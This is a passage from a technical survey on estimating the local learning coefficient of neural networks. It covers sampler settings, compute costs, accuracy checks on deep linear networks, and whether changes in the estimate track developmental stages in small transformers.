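| 20 spread across training, then 20 where the curve bends | 40 | 140 | 35 |
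| 30 spaced roughly logarithmically | 30 | 105 | 26 |

With 30 checkpoints, the last two would be about 30,000 steps apart, or a fifth of the run. These checkpoints suit a study of early training, but they would miss a brief change near the end.

Researchers can concentrate their estimates where the curve is changing by first measuring a coarse set of checkpoints and then adding more wherever the slope changes. This works well for broad changes, but it misses a brief dip that falls between two coarse checkpoints. A noisy estimate can also look like a change in slope and lead researchers to add checkpoints in a period when nothing happened. Repeating the suspicious estimate with new random numbers takes 3.5 hours, so it is worth doing before measuring several neighbouring checkpoints.

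The spacing between checkpoints also affects where the plateaus appear. Hoogland and colleagues say their stage boundaries depend on it, as well as on the amount of smoothing and the slope they count as flat. Late in the language model's training, they saw possible further stages but drew no conclusions because the estimates were too noisy. More checkpoints would help there only if each estimate were precise enough or the smoothing averaged over enough estimates.

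A faster measurement can help researchers choose the checkpoints at which to estimate the LLC. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, studied Pythia-1.4B at 19 checkpoints spaced roughly logarithmically across training. They ran 96 documents through the model once per checkpoint and, instead of estimating the LLC, measured how easily one document's internal representations could be told apart from those of the others and how many directions the representations varied in within a document.

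Together, the two properties define a region where the later layers of fully trained models end up. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of Pythia-1.4B's later-layer measurements inside that region jumped from almost none to the great majority. The curves of Urdshals and colleagues start at step 2,000, too late to show whether the LLC changed at the same time.

With at most 2,048 tokens per document, this method takes about 400 times less compute than one LLC estimate for the same model. However, the LLC can change without either of these two properties changing, so researchers who use the method to choose checkpoints should keep some LLC estimates in periods where neither property changes.

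EleutherAI published no checkpoint between steps 256 and 512, so Song and colleagues couldn't locate the jump more precisely. Anyone with the optimizer's saved state and the original data order could continue training from step 256 and save more checkpoints. Those 256 steps take about as much compute as 20 LLC estimates, so someone with enough compute to estimate a whole curve could also retrain a short stretch.

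### Fewer and shorter chains

Compute is proportional to the number of chains, so using one chain instead of four cuts it by three quarters. This doubles the random error of each estimate, but averaging over neighbouring checkpoints can recover some of the lost precision. If the LLC changes little across four checkpoints, averaging one chain from each is about as precise as averaging four chains at one checkpoint. Spreading the chains across checkpoints also shows more of how the LLC changes over time.

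This works best if the chains at neighbouring checkpoints use different random numbers, because shared random error doesn't average out. Shared error distorts the curve's slope less, since it moves neighbouring estimates up or down together.

With only one chain per checkpoint, it is impossible to detect a bad chain by comparing it with others. A compromise is to run four chains at every tenth checkpoint and one at each of the others. For all 154 Pythia-6.9B checkpoints, that would take about 177 H200-hours, compared with 539 for four chains at every checkpoint.

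Shortening the chains reduces compute proportionally, but the estimate then misses more of the shallow directions. Chains of 100 steps can still show some transitions. All checkpoints need the same chain length and burn-in, however, because the effect of a longer chain can be mistaken for greater network complexity.

Saving the final state of each chain makes it possible to extend the chain later if it turns out to be too short. For Pythia-6.9B, the current weights and RMSProp averages of four chains take about 220 GB at 32 bits. Saving them for every checkpoint would take 34 TB, 16 times as much as the checkpoints themselves, so it is more sensible to save them for only a few test checkpoints.

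### Using the same samples for other measurements

The same sampled weights can also be used to estimate susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions, which both depend on how two losses vary together across the samples. For a Bayesian influence function, these are the losses on a training example and a test question. If they tend to rise and fall together, the example probably affects how the model answers that question.

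Measuring how the losses on two examples vary together requires evaluating both examples at every sample used. The losses recorded for an LLC estimate aren't enough, because each step uses a different minibatch. Following 1,000 sequences during a Pythia-6.9B estimate would add 1,000 forward passes per sample, while an SGLD step on 32 sequences takes as much compute as 96 forward passes. The total time would rise from 3.5 hours to about 40.

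Evaluating the sequences at every tenth step would cut the total to about 7 hours but leave only 40 samples. Even if these were independent, a correlation calculated from them would have a standard error of about 0.16, which is too large to detect weak influences.

The saving is much larger when the LLC estimate reuses losses calculated for the other measurement. In the study of the Gemma 2 reward model, evaluating the training examples at one sample took as much compute as about 1,550 SGLD steps. Once those evaluations are done, an LLC estimate needs only a baseline loss and the average of the losses already calculated. Researchers planning both measurements should therefore combine them, provided that the same weights, dataset and sampler settings suit both.

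Researchers also have to choose the examples before sampling starts, because saving all 400 samples of Pythia-6.9B would take 5.5 TB per checkpoint at 16 bits, or 850 TB for the whole curve. For a single attention head, 400 samples take only 3.4 GB at 32 bits, which is easy to store.

Sharing doesn't help with refined LLCs, because the LLC for code needs a sampler that follows the loss on code. Recording the loss on code while the sampler follows the loss on general text shows how code performance responds to the sampler's changes to the weights.

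### Measures based on curvature

The Hessian trace is the most practical of the curvature measures. It is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of all its curvatures. The full matrix for Pythia-6.9B has 4.8 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to write out, but multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes only about as much compute as two ordinary gradients.

Wang and colleagues used a method named after Michael Hutchinson. It fills a vector v with +1s and −1s at random and calculates

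vᵀHv

where H is the Hessian. Each diagonal entry appears in the result multiplied by (±1)² = 1. Each off-diagonal entry has a random sign and averages to zero. The average over many vectors is therefore the trace.

The table compares the settings that Wang and colleagues used for the whole two-layer model. The last column counts each Hessian-vector product as two gradients and assumes batches of 100 sequences for the LLC.

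| Measure | Settings | Sequence gradients (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| LLC | 4 chains of 200 steps | 80,000 |
| Hessian trace | 50 vectors, 100 sequences | 10,000 |
| Fisher information trace | 5 vectors, 30 generated sequences | 300, plus generating the text |
| Approximate Hessian rank | 1 vector, 3 sequences, polynomial of degree 100 | 600 |

At these settings, the Hessian trace took about an eighth as much compute as an LLC estimate, and it needs much less tuning. Wang and colleagues found that using fewer vectors or sequences made the trace noisier but otherwise had little effect on the results.

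The trace showed some of the same changes as the LLC. It marked two of the language model's stage boundaries, but not the one at step 6,500, where the LLC began to fall. Later in training, the trace kept rising after the LLC had mostly levelled off. For individual heads, it partly separated those with different functions, but its peaks were harder to identify. On GitHub code, it was too noisy to support a conclusion. Wang and colleagues think their method of estimating the trace may have caused the noise, because some earlier runs with less compute were less noisy.

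The results were worse for the regression transformer. Hoogland and colleagues calculated its Hessian trace and largest curvatures, but these revealed only one of the four boundaries they had found with the LLC. From about step 20,000, the curvature fell while the LLC was still rising. These comparisons treat the LLC boundaries as the standard, so they show where the two measures disagree, but deciding which is right takes other evidence about the network.

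Some disagreement is expected, because the trace depends only on second derivatives and changes when a ReLU network is rescaled. A few very steep directions can also dominate the trace, whereas a quadratic direction can add at most one half to the LLC.

Agreement between the two measures is useful evidence because the trace uses second derivatives at a single point, while the LLC estimate uses gradients and losses at many nearby points. A badly chosen sampler step size, for example, affects only the LLC estimate. Computing the trace at every checkpoint would increase the compute by about an eighth at Wang and colleagues' settings.

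The other two curvature measures were less useful. To compute the Fisher information trace, the model has to generate new text at every checkpoint. The resulting curve looked like a noisier Hessian trace, so Wang and colleagues didn't pursue it.

The Hessian rank is more closely connected to the LLC, since half the rank is a lower bound on it. But computing the rank requires a threshold below which a curvature counts as zero, and Wang and colleagues found no clear place to set it. They tried a fixed threshold of 500 and one that varied with the largest curvature, and neither gave a curve that matched the known stages.

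Their rank estimates used very little data, which may be part of the problem. Estimating the rank with the 50 vectors and 100 sequences they used for the trace would take about a million sequence gradients, more than 12 times the compute of the LLC estimate that the rank was supposed to replace.

For individual heads, ablation takes less compute than any of these. Researchers remove a head's output, or replace it with an average or with its output on another text, and record how much the loss rises. Testing one head on 1,000 sequences takes 1,000 forward passes, plus 1,000 for a baseline that all heads can share. The refined LLC takes at least 80,000 forward passes per head, plus the backward passes.

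Wang and colleagues found that ablating each head, by replacing its output with its output on another text, ranked the heads at the end of training in nearly the same order as the refined LLC did. Ablation made one unusual head easier to spot but separated one of the induction heads less clearly from the rest. It is a good first test for choosing which of Pythia-6.9B's 1,024 heads to sample. It can't replace an LLC curve for the whole network, because it measures how much the model depends on a component, not the model's overall complexity.

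## How accurate are the estimates where the true value is known?

In deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, well-tuned LLC estimates come close to the true values. For most other networks, an exact calculation needs a change of coordinates that nobody knows how to find, so the evidence for accuracy comes mainly from deep linear networks.

Estimates can also be checked on a smaller scale, in models with two parameters. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues propose their exact algorithm partly to calibrate samplers. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses the losses u² and u²v², which both have an LLC of 1/2, and runs the sampler with exact gradients so that minibatch noise can't affect its path.

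The second of these losses has multiplicity m = 2, which causes an error that no sampler can remove. Averaging exactly over the square [−1, 1]² gives an estimate of 0.41 at nβ = 10,000, and halving the error would require nβ to be about 700 million. The error is roughly (m − 1)/log(nβ), so it matters much less when the LLC is in the thousands.

### Aoyagi's formula

Aoyagi's theorem gives the learning coefficient of a deep linear network from the widths of its layers and the rank of the matrix that they multiply out to. The rank is the number of independent directions in the output. With unequal widths, the formula first picks out a set of the narrowest layers. For N weight matrices of size d × d whose product has rank r, it simplifies to

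λ = r(2d − r)/2 + [(N + 1)Δ² + a(N − a)]/(4N)

Here Δ = d − r, and a is the remainder when Δ is divided by N.

The smallest interesting case has two 2 × 2 matrices whose product should be zero. Then d = 2, r = 0, N = 2, Δ = 2 and a = 0, so λ = 3 · 4/8 = 1.5. The network has eight parameters, so half the parameter count is 4. Adding more 2 × 2 layers leaves λ at 1.5, although each one adds four parameters. For ten layers of width 1,000 and a product of rank 500, the formula gives 443,750, while half the parameter count is 5 million.

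The theorem gives the lowest LLC among all the weight settings that produce the right function, so other settings can have a higher one. In the 2 × 2 example, suppose the first matrix is zero and the second is invertible. Changing any of the first matrix's four weights raises the loss, while changing the second matrix alone has no effect, so the LLC is 4/2 = 2. If both matrices are zero, the network computes the same function, but the LLC is 1.5.

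### Minibatches against full gradients

Furman and Lau first tested whether minibatches distort the estimate. They drew random weights for a ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and ten outputs, then used that network to label the data, so those weights were an exact minimum. They estimated the LLC at that minimum with SGLD and with MALA, which uses full gradients and rejects some steps to correct numerical errors.

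The datasets ranged from 100 to 100,000 examples. SGLD used batches of 32, and both samplers used a step size of 0.00001 and the theoretical temperature. The two samplers' estimates agreed at every dataset size, and SGLD took far less time on the large datasets.

The comparison put SGLD at a disadvantage, as Lau and colleagues point out, because SGLD used minibatches to measure the loss as well as the gradients. But nobody knows the true LLC of this network. If chains of this length and step size explore its shallow directions too slowly, both estimates would be too low and could still agree.

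### Deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters

The next test compared estimates with Aoyagi's formula. Furman and Lau generated random deep linear networks and gave each weight matrix a 50% chance of having its rank reduced to a random value. The number of networks depended on the compute available:

| Approximate parameters | Networks |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 100 |
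| 1 million | 99 |
| 10 million | 93 |
| 100 million | 54 |

The estimates followed the theoretical values at every size. Furman and Lau plot the relative errors but don't give averages, so it is hard to summarize the error as a single percentage. Some chains diverged, and the plots show accuracy only for those that returned a number.

The estimates remained accurate when the test was repeated at trained weights, found by 50,000 steps of gradient descent with momentum. This matters because in practice researchers never have the exact minimum of the population loss. The result also suggests that using the same data for training and estimation does little harm, at least in these networks.

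Lau and colleagues, whose paper includes the same experiments, report that the 600 runs took about 150 A100-hours, or about 15 minutes each. They say the search for sampler settings added little to their overall compute.

The weakness of this test is that the formula may not give the true LLC at the minimum being tested. Furman and Lau estimated the LLC at a randomly chosen minimum, but Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC of any minimum. They expected the two values to be close but couldn't be certain. Where the values differ, an estimate that matches the formula is too low. In the 2 × 2 example, it could be 25% too low.

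The data were also unusually clean because Furman and Lau added no noise to the labels. At the true weights, every example therefore has zero loss and zero gradient, so every minibatch gives the exact gradient. With noisy labels, the gradient there would vary with the examples in the minibatch. At the settings for networks of 100,000 parameters, this variation would add about 26% to the variance of each step for a weight whose gradient has a variance of 1 across examples.

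### Rescaling ReLU layers

Dividing a ReLU layer's incoming weights by a positive factor α and multiplying its outgoing weights by α doesn't change the true LLC. Furman and Lau varied α over eight orders of magnitude in a small network, and the estimated LLC also stayed constant up to statistical error.

To achieve this, Furman and Lau had to set a separate step size for each layer by hand. Rescaling makes the loss very steep in the shrunken layer and very shallow in the stretched one, so a single step size would have to be tiny. The step size should be divided by α² in the shrunken layer and multiplied by α² in the stretched one. The paper swaps these factors, presumably by mistake, since the printed version would make the steep layer even less stable.

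With the correct factors, every step in the rescaled network is a rescaled copy of a step in the original network, apart from the pull towards the starting weights, so the sampled losses are almost the same by construction. The test is a useful check of the code, but it doesn't show that the estimate is invariant when α is unknown.

RMSProp, the usual automatic method, only partly corrects the problem. Shrinking a layer's weights 100-fold makes its gradients 100 times larger, so RMSProp makes the step size 100 times smaller. But full invariance requires a step size 10,000 times smaller. The remaining mismatch is still much smaller than with plain SGLD.

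### A benchmark with exact local values

Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland fixed the problem of the lower bound in *From Global to Local*. They generate weights for which the LLC is known exactly at that point:

1. Choose a number of layers and a common width.
2. Fill each weight matrix with zeros and ones, with at most one 1 in each row and column. The ranks of all the products of neighbouring layers are then easy to read off.
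3. Multiply each matrix by random invertible matrices, chosen so that the ones inserted between two layers cancel. This makes the weights look less artificial and leaves the LLC unchanged.

Hitchcock and Hoogland's special parameters use the same pattern of ones in every layer. These are the most degenerate settings, and Aoyagi's formula is exact for them. In the 2 × 2 example, setting both matrices to zero gives a special parameter. For generic parameters, the rank and the pattern vary from layer to layer. A theorem by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi gives the LLC in this case, but calculating it requires solving a series of integer optimization problems. Hitchcock and Hoogland could do this only for networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, while they used special parameters for networks with up to 100 million.

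They compared five samplers on 100 problems in each size class. Every run used a million examples, batches of 500, the theoretical temperature and one chain of 50,000 steps, of which they kept the last 10%. If each run took 15 minutes, as in the earlier experiments, testing one sampler at one step size on 100 problems would take 25 A100-hours.

The table describes the samplers and their results on the small networks, where both kinds of parameter are available.

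| Sampler | Difference from plain SGLD | Special parameters | Generic parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | none | too low, widely spread | accurate |
| RMSProp SGLD | separate step size for each weight | about right or slightly high | too high |
| Adam SGLD | as RMSProp, and averages recent gradients | slightly high | too high |
| SGHMC | carries momentum from step to step | fairly accurate | accurate, less spread |
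| SGNHT | as SGHMC, with friction that adjusts itself | fairly accurate | accurate, less spread |

SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall on these small networks. RMSProp and Adam did better on special parameters in networks of a million parameters or more. All five samplers reached an average error near zero at some step size, but RMSProp and Adam did so over a wider range of step sizes. At the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate on average, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. The advantage of RMSProp and Adam was clear at 10 million parameters and narrower at 100 million.

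Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp to Adam because its failures are easier to see. When the step size is too large, RMSProp's loss trace spikes and the estimate jumps to many times the theoretical maximum of half the parameter count. Adam's estimates get worse gradually, with no obvious sign in the trace, so its failures are much riskier when the network's true LLC is unknown.

They also measured how often a sampler ranks two networks correctly, since most applications compare estimates. RMSProp and Adam again did best in the larger networks, and they ranked networks well even at step sizes too small to give accurate values. Two estimates that are each 50% too low, for example, are still in the right order. This is encouraging for curves over training, but the test is easier than comparing neighbouring checkpoints. In the 10-million-parameter class, widths range from 500 to 2,000, and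 that fourfold difference alone can change the LLC 16-fold.

RMSProp's overestimation at generic parameters is a bigger concern for such curves. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for it, and they can't test whether it persists in large networks. If training moves a network between more and less degenerate regions, a bias that depends on degeneracy could exaggerate or hide part of the change in the learning coefficient.

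They also tried RMSProp and plain SGLD on single attention heads in a four-layer language model, where they could only test whether the estimates were consistent. RMSProp gave similar curves over training across a range of step sizes, but plain SGLD did not. Each curve took about 15 minutes on a TPUv4, compared with about an hour to train the model. At that rate, one curve for each of the 32 heads would take eight hours.

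### What the theory guarantees

No theorem yet explains why these estimates are accurate. Watanabe's result applies to exact averages over a bounded set of parameters, but the pull towards the checkpoint only makes distant weights unlikely, without excluding them. Lau and colleagues show that a version of the free energy formula holds with the pull in place. They conjecture that its coefficient equals the LLC for suitable values of γ, but they haven't proved this or determined which values are suitable.

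Proofs that the SGLD sampler converges usually assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks violate this assumption. With N layers, the output is a polynomial of degree N in the weights. The squared error therefore has degree 2N, and its gradient can grow like the distance to the power 2N − 1, which is the cube of the distance for two layers.

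On a single weight w with loss w⁴, SGLD eventually diverges however small the step size is. Ignoring the noise and the pull toward the starting point, one step multiplies w by 1 − 2η·nβ·w². When w² is above 1/(η·nβ), the step overshoots zero and lands further from it than it started, and the next step overshoots by even more. Random noise will eventually push the weight into this region.

In practice, the sampler can take extremely long to reach the dangerous region. With η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 100,000 examples, as in Furman and Lau's smallest networks, that region starts at about w = 15. The sampler typically stays within about 0.07 of zero, about 1/200 of that distance, so a chain of 10,000 steps is very unlikely to get there. This makes the good results less surprising, but it is far from a proof for a network with millions of interacting weights.

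SGLD can sample inaccurately even when the loss is well behaved. *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Brosse, Moulines and Durmus, 2018) examines losses shaped like a single bowl, with the step size inversely proportional to the size of the dataset. It shows that as the dataset grows, SGLD's long-run distribution remains clearly different from the target and resembles that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The cause is minibatch noise, particularly the part that remains at the minimum. Furman and Lau's tests couldn't reveal this problem because their data is noiseless, which removes that part. Hitchcock and Hoogland add noise to their labels, so their benchmark is better evidence here.

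*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that when the minima form a flat valley, a sampler with a small step size drifts along it towards its more degenerate parts. A long chain that starts at a generic parameter could therefore end up measuring a more degenerate region nearby, with a lower LLC. The theory requires a smooth (analytic) loss, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks.

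### Learning rate, batch size and momentum

For networks without a known LLC, researchers can still check whether the estimate moves in the expected direction. Lau and colleagues did this with ResNet18 and found that training choices that usually improve generalization also lowered the estimate. They tested five learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2, seven batch sizes from 16 to 1,024 and ten momentum values from 0 to 0.9, with five seeds for each. The learning-rate and batch-size results were similar when they added momentum. Penalizing large weights, which discourages complex solutions more directly, also lowered the estimate.

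The sampler settings stayed fixed within each set of runs, and the few negative or diverged estimates were removed by hand. The 208 ResNet18 training runs took 287 GPU-hours, including the LLC estimates made during training. In the learning-rate experiments, LLC estimation processed about 12 times as many images as training.

In another experiment, Lau and colleagues trained a network of 1.9 million parameters on handwritten digits 80 times with ordinary SGD and 80 times with entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to find broad low-loss regions. As they predicted, the estimates were lower with entropy-SGD. Estimates for both optimizers were around 1,000 and varied little between runs.

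These results show that the estimate responds sensibly to training, but a simpler measure of curvature might respond in the same way. The ResNet18 chains were too short for shallow directions to settle, so a direction with a curvature of 1 contributes about 0.46 to the estimate and one with a curvature of 0.1 contributes about 0.12, when both should contribute 0.5. If a higher learning rate leads to flatter minima, the estimate would fall even if the true LLC stayed the same.

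### From linear networks to transformers

SGLD with minibatches can recover the known LLC of deep linear networks with 100 million parameters, even though that LLC is far below half the parameter count. The method can therefore work in at least some large models. This is weaker evidence that it works on transformers, because linear networks are degenerate in a limited way.

In a deep linear network, the LLC is always half the difference between the dimension of the parameter space and the dimension of the largest nearby piece of the zero-loss set. For other models, this value is only an upper bound. For example, the toy loss w₁²·w₂⁴ is zero along two lines in a plane, so the formula gives (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2, but the true LLC is 1/4. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn against extrapolating from linear networks because a sampler could pass every test on them and still be inaccurate for this kind of degeneracy.

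One part of a transformer does behave like a linear network. An attention head multiplies two weight matrices, the query and key matrices, to decide how much weight each token gets. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, studied this part in transformers that process graphs, with all other weights frozen. If different products of the two matrices always give different attention patterns, the LLC is the same as for a two-layer linear network. For d-dimensional inputs, k-dimensional queries and keys, and a product of full rank k, it is

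λ = (2dk − k²)/2

With d = 256 and k = 32, this gives 7,680, compared with 8,192 for half the parameter count. The result assumes that another network of the same form generated the data, and the condition on attention patterns must be checked for each dataset. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest using such values to test estimators, but nobody appears to have done so yet.

The sampler settings also differ. Furman and Lau's largest tests used a far higher nβ, a far weaker pull and chains 500 times longer than the Pythia-6.9B estimates did, so accuracy in those tests is weak evidence of accuracy with the Pythia settings. Ji and colleagues also found that the sampler leaves the local neighbourhood in Pythia models.

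Researchers could test the effect of the Pythia settings on deep linear networks with a known LLC. Four chains of 100 steps together take less than 1% as many steps as one of Furman and Lau's chains for a large network, so the test would need very little compute. It would show how far the estimates fall below the true value and, more importantly for training curves, whether they still rank networks with similar LLCs correctly.

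## Do changes in the estimate during training reflect changes in the network?

In small networks, large changes in the LLC estimate often coincide with changes in what the network has learned. But the estimate can also change when what the network has learned stays the same, partly because most checkpoints don't meet the conditions under which the LLC is defined.

### Checkpoints that aren't minima

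The local learning coefficient is defined at a local minimum of the loss. At a checkpoint from the middle of training, the loss still slopes downwards in some directions, and the sampler's gradient steps move the weights in those directions. The sampled losses therefore include both the increase caused by the sampler's noise and the decrease caused by this descent.

We can calculate the size of the fall for directions in which the loss slopes steadily and has little curvature. The sampler settles partway down the slope, where the pull towards the checkpoint balances the gradient. Together, these directions change the estimate by

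−(nβ)²·‖∇L‖²/γ

Here ‖∇L‖² is the sum of the squared slopes. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the values used for Pythia, a squared gradient of 1 lowers the estimate by 3. With γ = 30 it lowers the estimate by 30, making it negative if the other directions contribute less than 30. With no pull (γ = 0), the chain never settles. At a step size of 0.001, the estimate from the current loss would fall by 0.45 at every step, which appears in the trace as a steady downward drift.

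A saddle point causes a different problem, because the slope there is zero but the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. The pull can hold the sampler in place only if γ is larger than nβ times the downward curvature. At the Pythia settings, the downward curvature must be less than 10. If it is larger, the sampler moves away from the saddle until the loss starts to curve upwards again.

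A strong pull therefore prevents most negative estimates, but it doesn't remove the effect of the slope. If the squared gradient falls from 10 to 1 during training while the curvature around the weights stays the same, the estimate rises by 27 at the Pythia settings. Researchers can check for this by computing the gradient on two separate large batches at each checkpoint and taking the dot product of the two gradients, which estimates the squared gradient without counting minibatch noise. This takes about as much compute as a few sampler steps.

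Another check is to vary γ, because the slope's effect is inversely proportional to it. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes choosing γ from a range in which small changes don't affect the estimate. If this holds at a mid-training checkpoint, the slope is unlikely to contribute much to the estimate there.

Researchers who use the estimator throughout training defend it mainly by saying that it works. Hoogland and colleagues find it surprising that the estimator gives sensible results far from any minimum, and they leave explaining this as an open problem. They speculate that the estimate may describe a different landscape, in which the current weights are at equilibrium.

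Wang and colleagues can't guarantee the values of their estimates for a transformer, but they believe the order is right, so that if one attention head has a higher estimate than another, its true LLC is also higher. That is plausible for two heads at the same checkpoint. Comparing two checkpoints is harder, because the slope may have changed between them.

### Deep linear networks moving between saddles

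Furman and Lau tested the estimator on a training run in which they knew what the network was learning and when. They trained deep linear networks with five inputs and five outputs on 10,000 examples without noise. The target matrix multiplied the five inputs by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50.

If such a network starts with very small weights, it learns the target one direction at a time. The loss stays almost level while the weights pass close to a saddle, drops as the network learns another direction, then levels off near the next saddle. Each drop raises the rank of the network's overall matrix by one, not counting directions too weak to matter. Jacot and colleagues described this pattern in 2021, and Furman and Lau copied their set-up.

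A network near a saddle isn't at a minimum, so Furman and Lau changed the dataset. At each checkpoint, they kept the inputs but replaced the correct outputs with the network's current outputs. The network's loss on this dataset is zero, the lowest a squared error can be, so every checkpoint is a minimum and the estimate can't be negative.

Every drop in the training loss came with a rise in the estimate, although each chain ran for only 100 steps, with batches of 128 examples. Even the shortest chains in the paper's accuracy tests processed about 390 times as many examples.

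A calculation suggests that the true LLC was 12.5 at every checkpoint and did not rise at the transitions. The network's overall matrix has 25 entries. If the hidden layers have at least five units and the weight matrices have full rank, as they almost always do with random starting weights, small changes to the weights can alter all 25 entries independently. The loss on the relabelled data is then quadratic in 25 directions and flat in the rest, which gives an LLC of 25/2 = 12.5.

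What changes during training is how steep those 25 directions are. When the network has learned r of the five directions in the target, 10r − r² of the 25 are steep and the others are almost flat. Each steep direction contributes up to one half:

| Directions learned | Steep directions | Their contribution | True LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 12.5 |
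| 3 | 21 | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

All the values in the table are calculated, not read from Furman and Lau's plots. A chain of 100 small steps is too short for its estimate to reflect the shallow directions as well as the steep ones, which would explain why the estimate rises with each transition. The experiment is good evidence that a short chain can show when a network changes, but it probably does so because its estimate is inaccurate. A chain long enough to measure the LLC correctly would return about 12.5 every time and would not show the transitions.

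Furman and Lau note that these transitions are visible in the training loss, so the LLC is not needed to find them. The experiment tests the method in a case where the answer is known.

The relabelling could also help with language models. The sampler would score the sampled weights against the probabilities that the checkpoint's own weights give, rather than against the actual next token, so the checkpoint would always be a minimum of the loss. This takes one extra forward pass per step, or about a third more compute. The estimate would instead measure how easily the weights can move without changing the network's predictions, whether or not those predictions are good.

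### Stages in two small transformers

The best-known evidence from transformers comes from Hoogland and colleagues, who trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and a much smaller transformer that learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. They divided each training run into stages at its LLC plateaus, then looked for changes in the network's behaviour and structure within each stage.

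For the language model, they found:

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | What changed in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learned which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learned common longer sequences and began using token positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Began forming heads that attend to the previous token |
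| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Formed induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |

Some of these matches are quite precise. One test of whether the model was using token positions was to set its position information to zero. This made almost no difference to the loss until the boundary between LM1 and LM2, after which the losses with and without the information diverged. The model's predictions were also closest to simple two-token statistics around the same boundary.

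Other changes are spread across stages. The previous-token heads kept developing through LM4. The heads that later became the induction circuit began to work together in LM2, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's outputs.

The regression transformer also went through five stages:

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | What changed in the network |
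|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learned the best guess that ignores the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learned to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Became worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Many normalization weights had shrunk to zero |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing significant found |

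In the late stages, the loss hardly changes while the estimate falls by 56. Hoogland and colleagues think the shrinking normalization weights explain part of this. When such a weight reaches zero, the output no longer depends on many of the weights connected to it. Each quadratic direction that becomes flat lowers the LLC by one half, so the fall of 44 in LR4 is equivalent to losing about 88 such directions.

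Hoogland and colleagues trained each model from five seeds and found largely the same stages across seeds. All five regression runs had the same five stages. All five language-model runs had stages LM1 to LM4, but in three of them LM5 split into two stages. The dip in the estimate during LM3 is so small that it could easily be noise in a single run, so its appearance in all five is important evidence that it is real.

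Agreement across seeds can't rule out an error that affects every run in the same way. For example, the gradient is usually larger before the loss levels off, and this would raise the estimate early in training for every seed. Agreement also doesn't show that the LLC is the best way to find the boundaries. In the regression transformer, two of the four boundaries are clearly visible in the loss.

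The stages are also long, so a change can easily fall inside one. LM2 ends at seven times the step number at which it begins, and LR2 ends at 40 times. Hoogland and colleagues chose what to look for after seeing the curve, and they describe the match as rough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that researchers across the field match the transitions to known events after training has finished, and that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happens.

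### Other small models

Estimates also fall in models other than the regression transformer. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, a forum post about small transformers trained to sort lists, reports that the LLC decreases as attention heads specialize. These decreases don't fit the simplest account of learning in singular learning theory, in which the loss falls and the LLC rises at each transition. The theory does allow the LLC to fall at constant loss, because that also lowers the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say nobody has a full theoretical account of when this should happen.

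*Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (2026) studies networks that first memorize their training data and begin to generalize much later. It derives exact LLC formulas for networks with quadratic activations, and finds that the LLC curve tracks the emergence of generalization. The formulas give researchers exact values to compare the estimates with in a nonlinear network.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives a rare figure for the variation between seeds. It trains an agent, which also goes through distinct phases, to find the shortest path across a grid. Across 25 seeds, the LLC estimate in the first phase was 28.4 ± 5.7. If 5.7 is the standard deviation, two runs in that phase will typically differ by about 8. A difference of that size between one run in the first phase and another run in a later phase would therefore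 be very little evidence that the phases differ. Comparisons within a run are safer because they cancel any effect of the seed that stays constant during training.

### A test in which the estimate moved without a transition

The toy model of superposition is a small network that compresses several input features into two numbers and reconstructs the features from them. The features are sparse, meaning that most are zero at any given time, so the network can store more than two by letting them share directions. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that the LLC estimate changes suddenly when this model switches between ways of arranging its features. Neubauer and Assis later reproduced their results and extended the experiments to a wide range of sparsities, starting from both optimal and random weights.

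An informal test from May 2026 checked how dependable this is. The experimenter trained the model from 20 seeds with identical settings and tracked the effective rank of its weight matrix, which measures how many directions the matrix uses. Only about a quarter of the seeds showed the textbook pattern, in which the effective rank stays level at about 1.81 and then jumps to 2.00.

In the runs with a clean jump, the LLC estimate at the jump was higher than at randomly chosen points of the same run. The jump came well after the network had begun to represent its features, at around step 700, and the estimate showed the jump but not the earlier change.

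The experimenter then trained the model at a sparsity of 0.3, where it keeps two features and no jump occurs. The estimate drifted about three times as far over training as it had at the original sparsity of 0.7, although it should have changed little if such jumps were the main cause of its movement.

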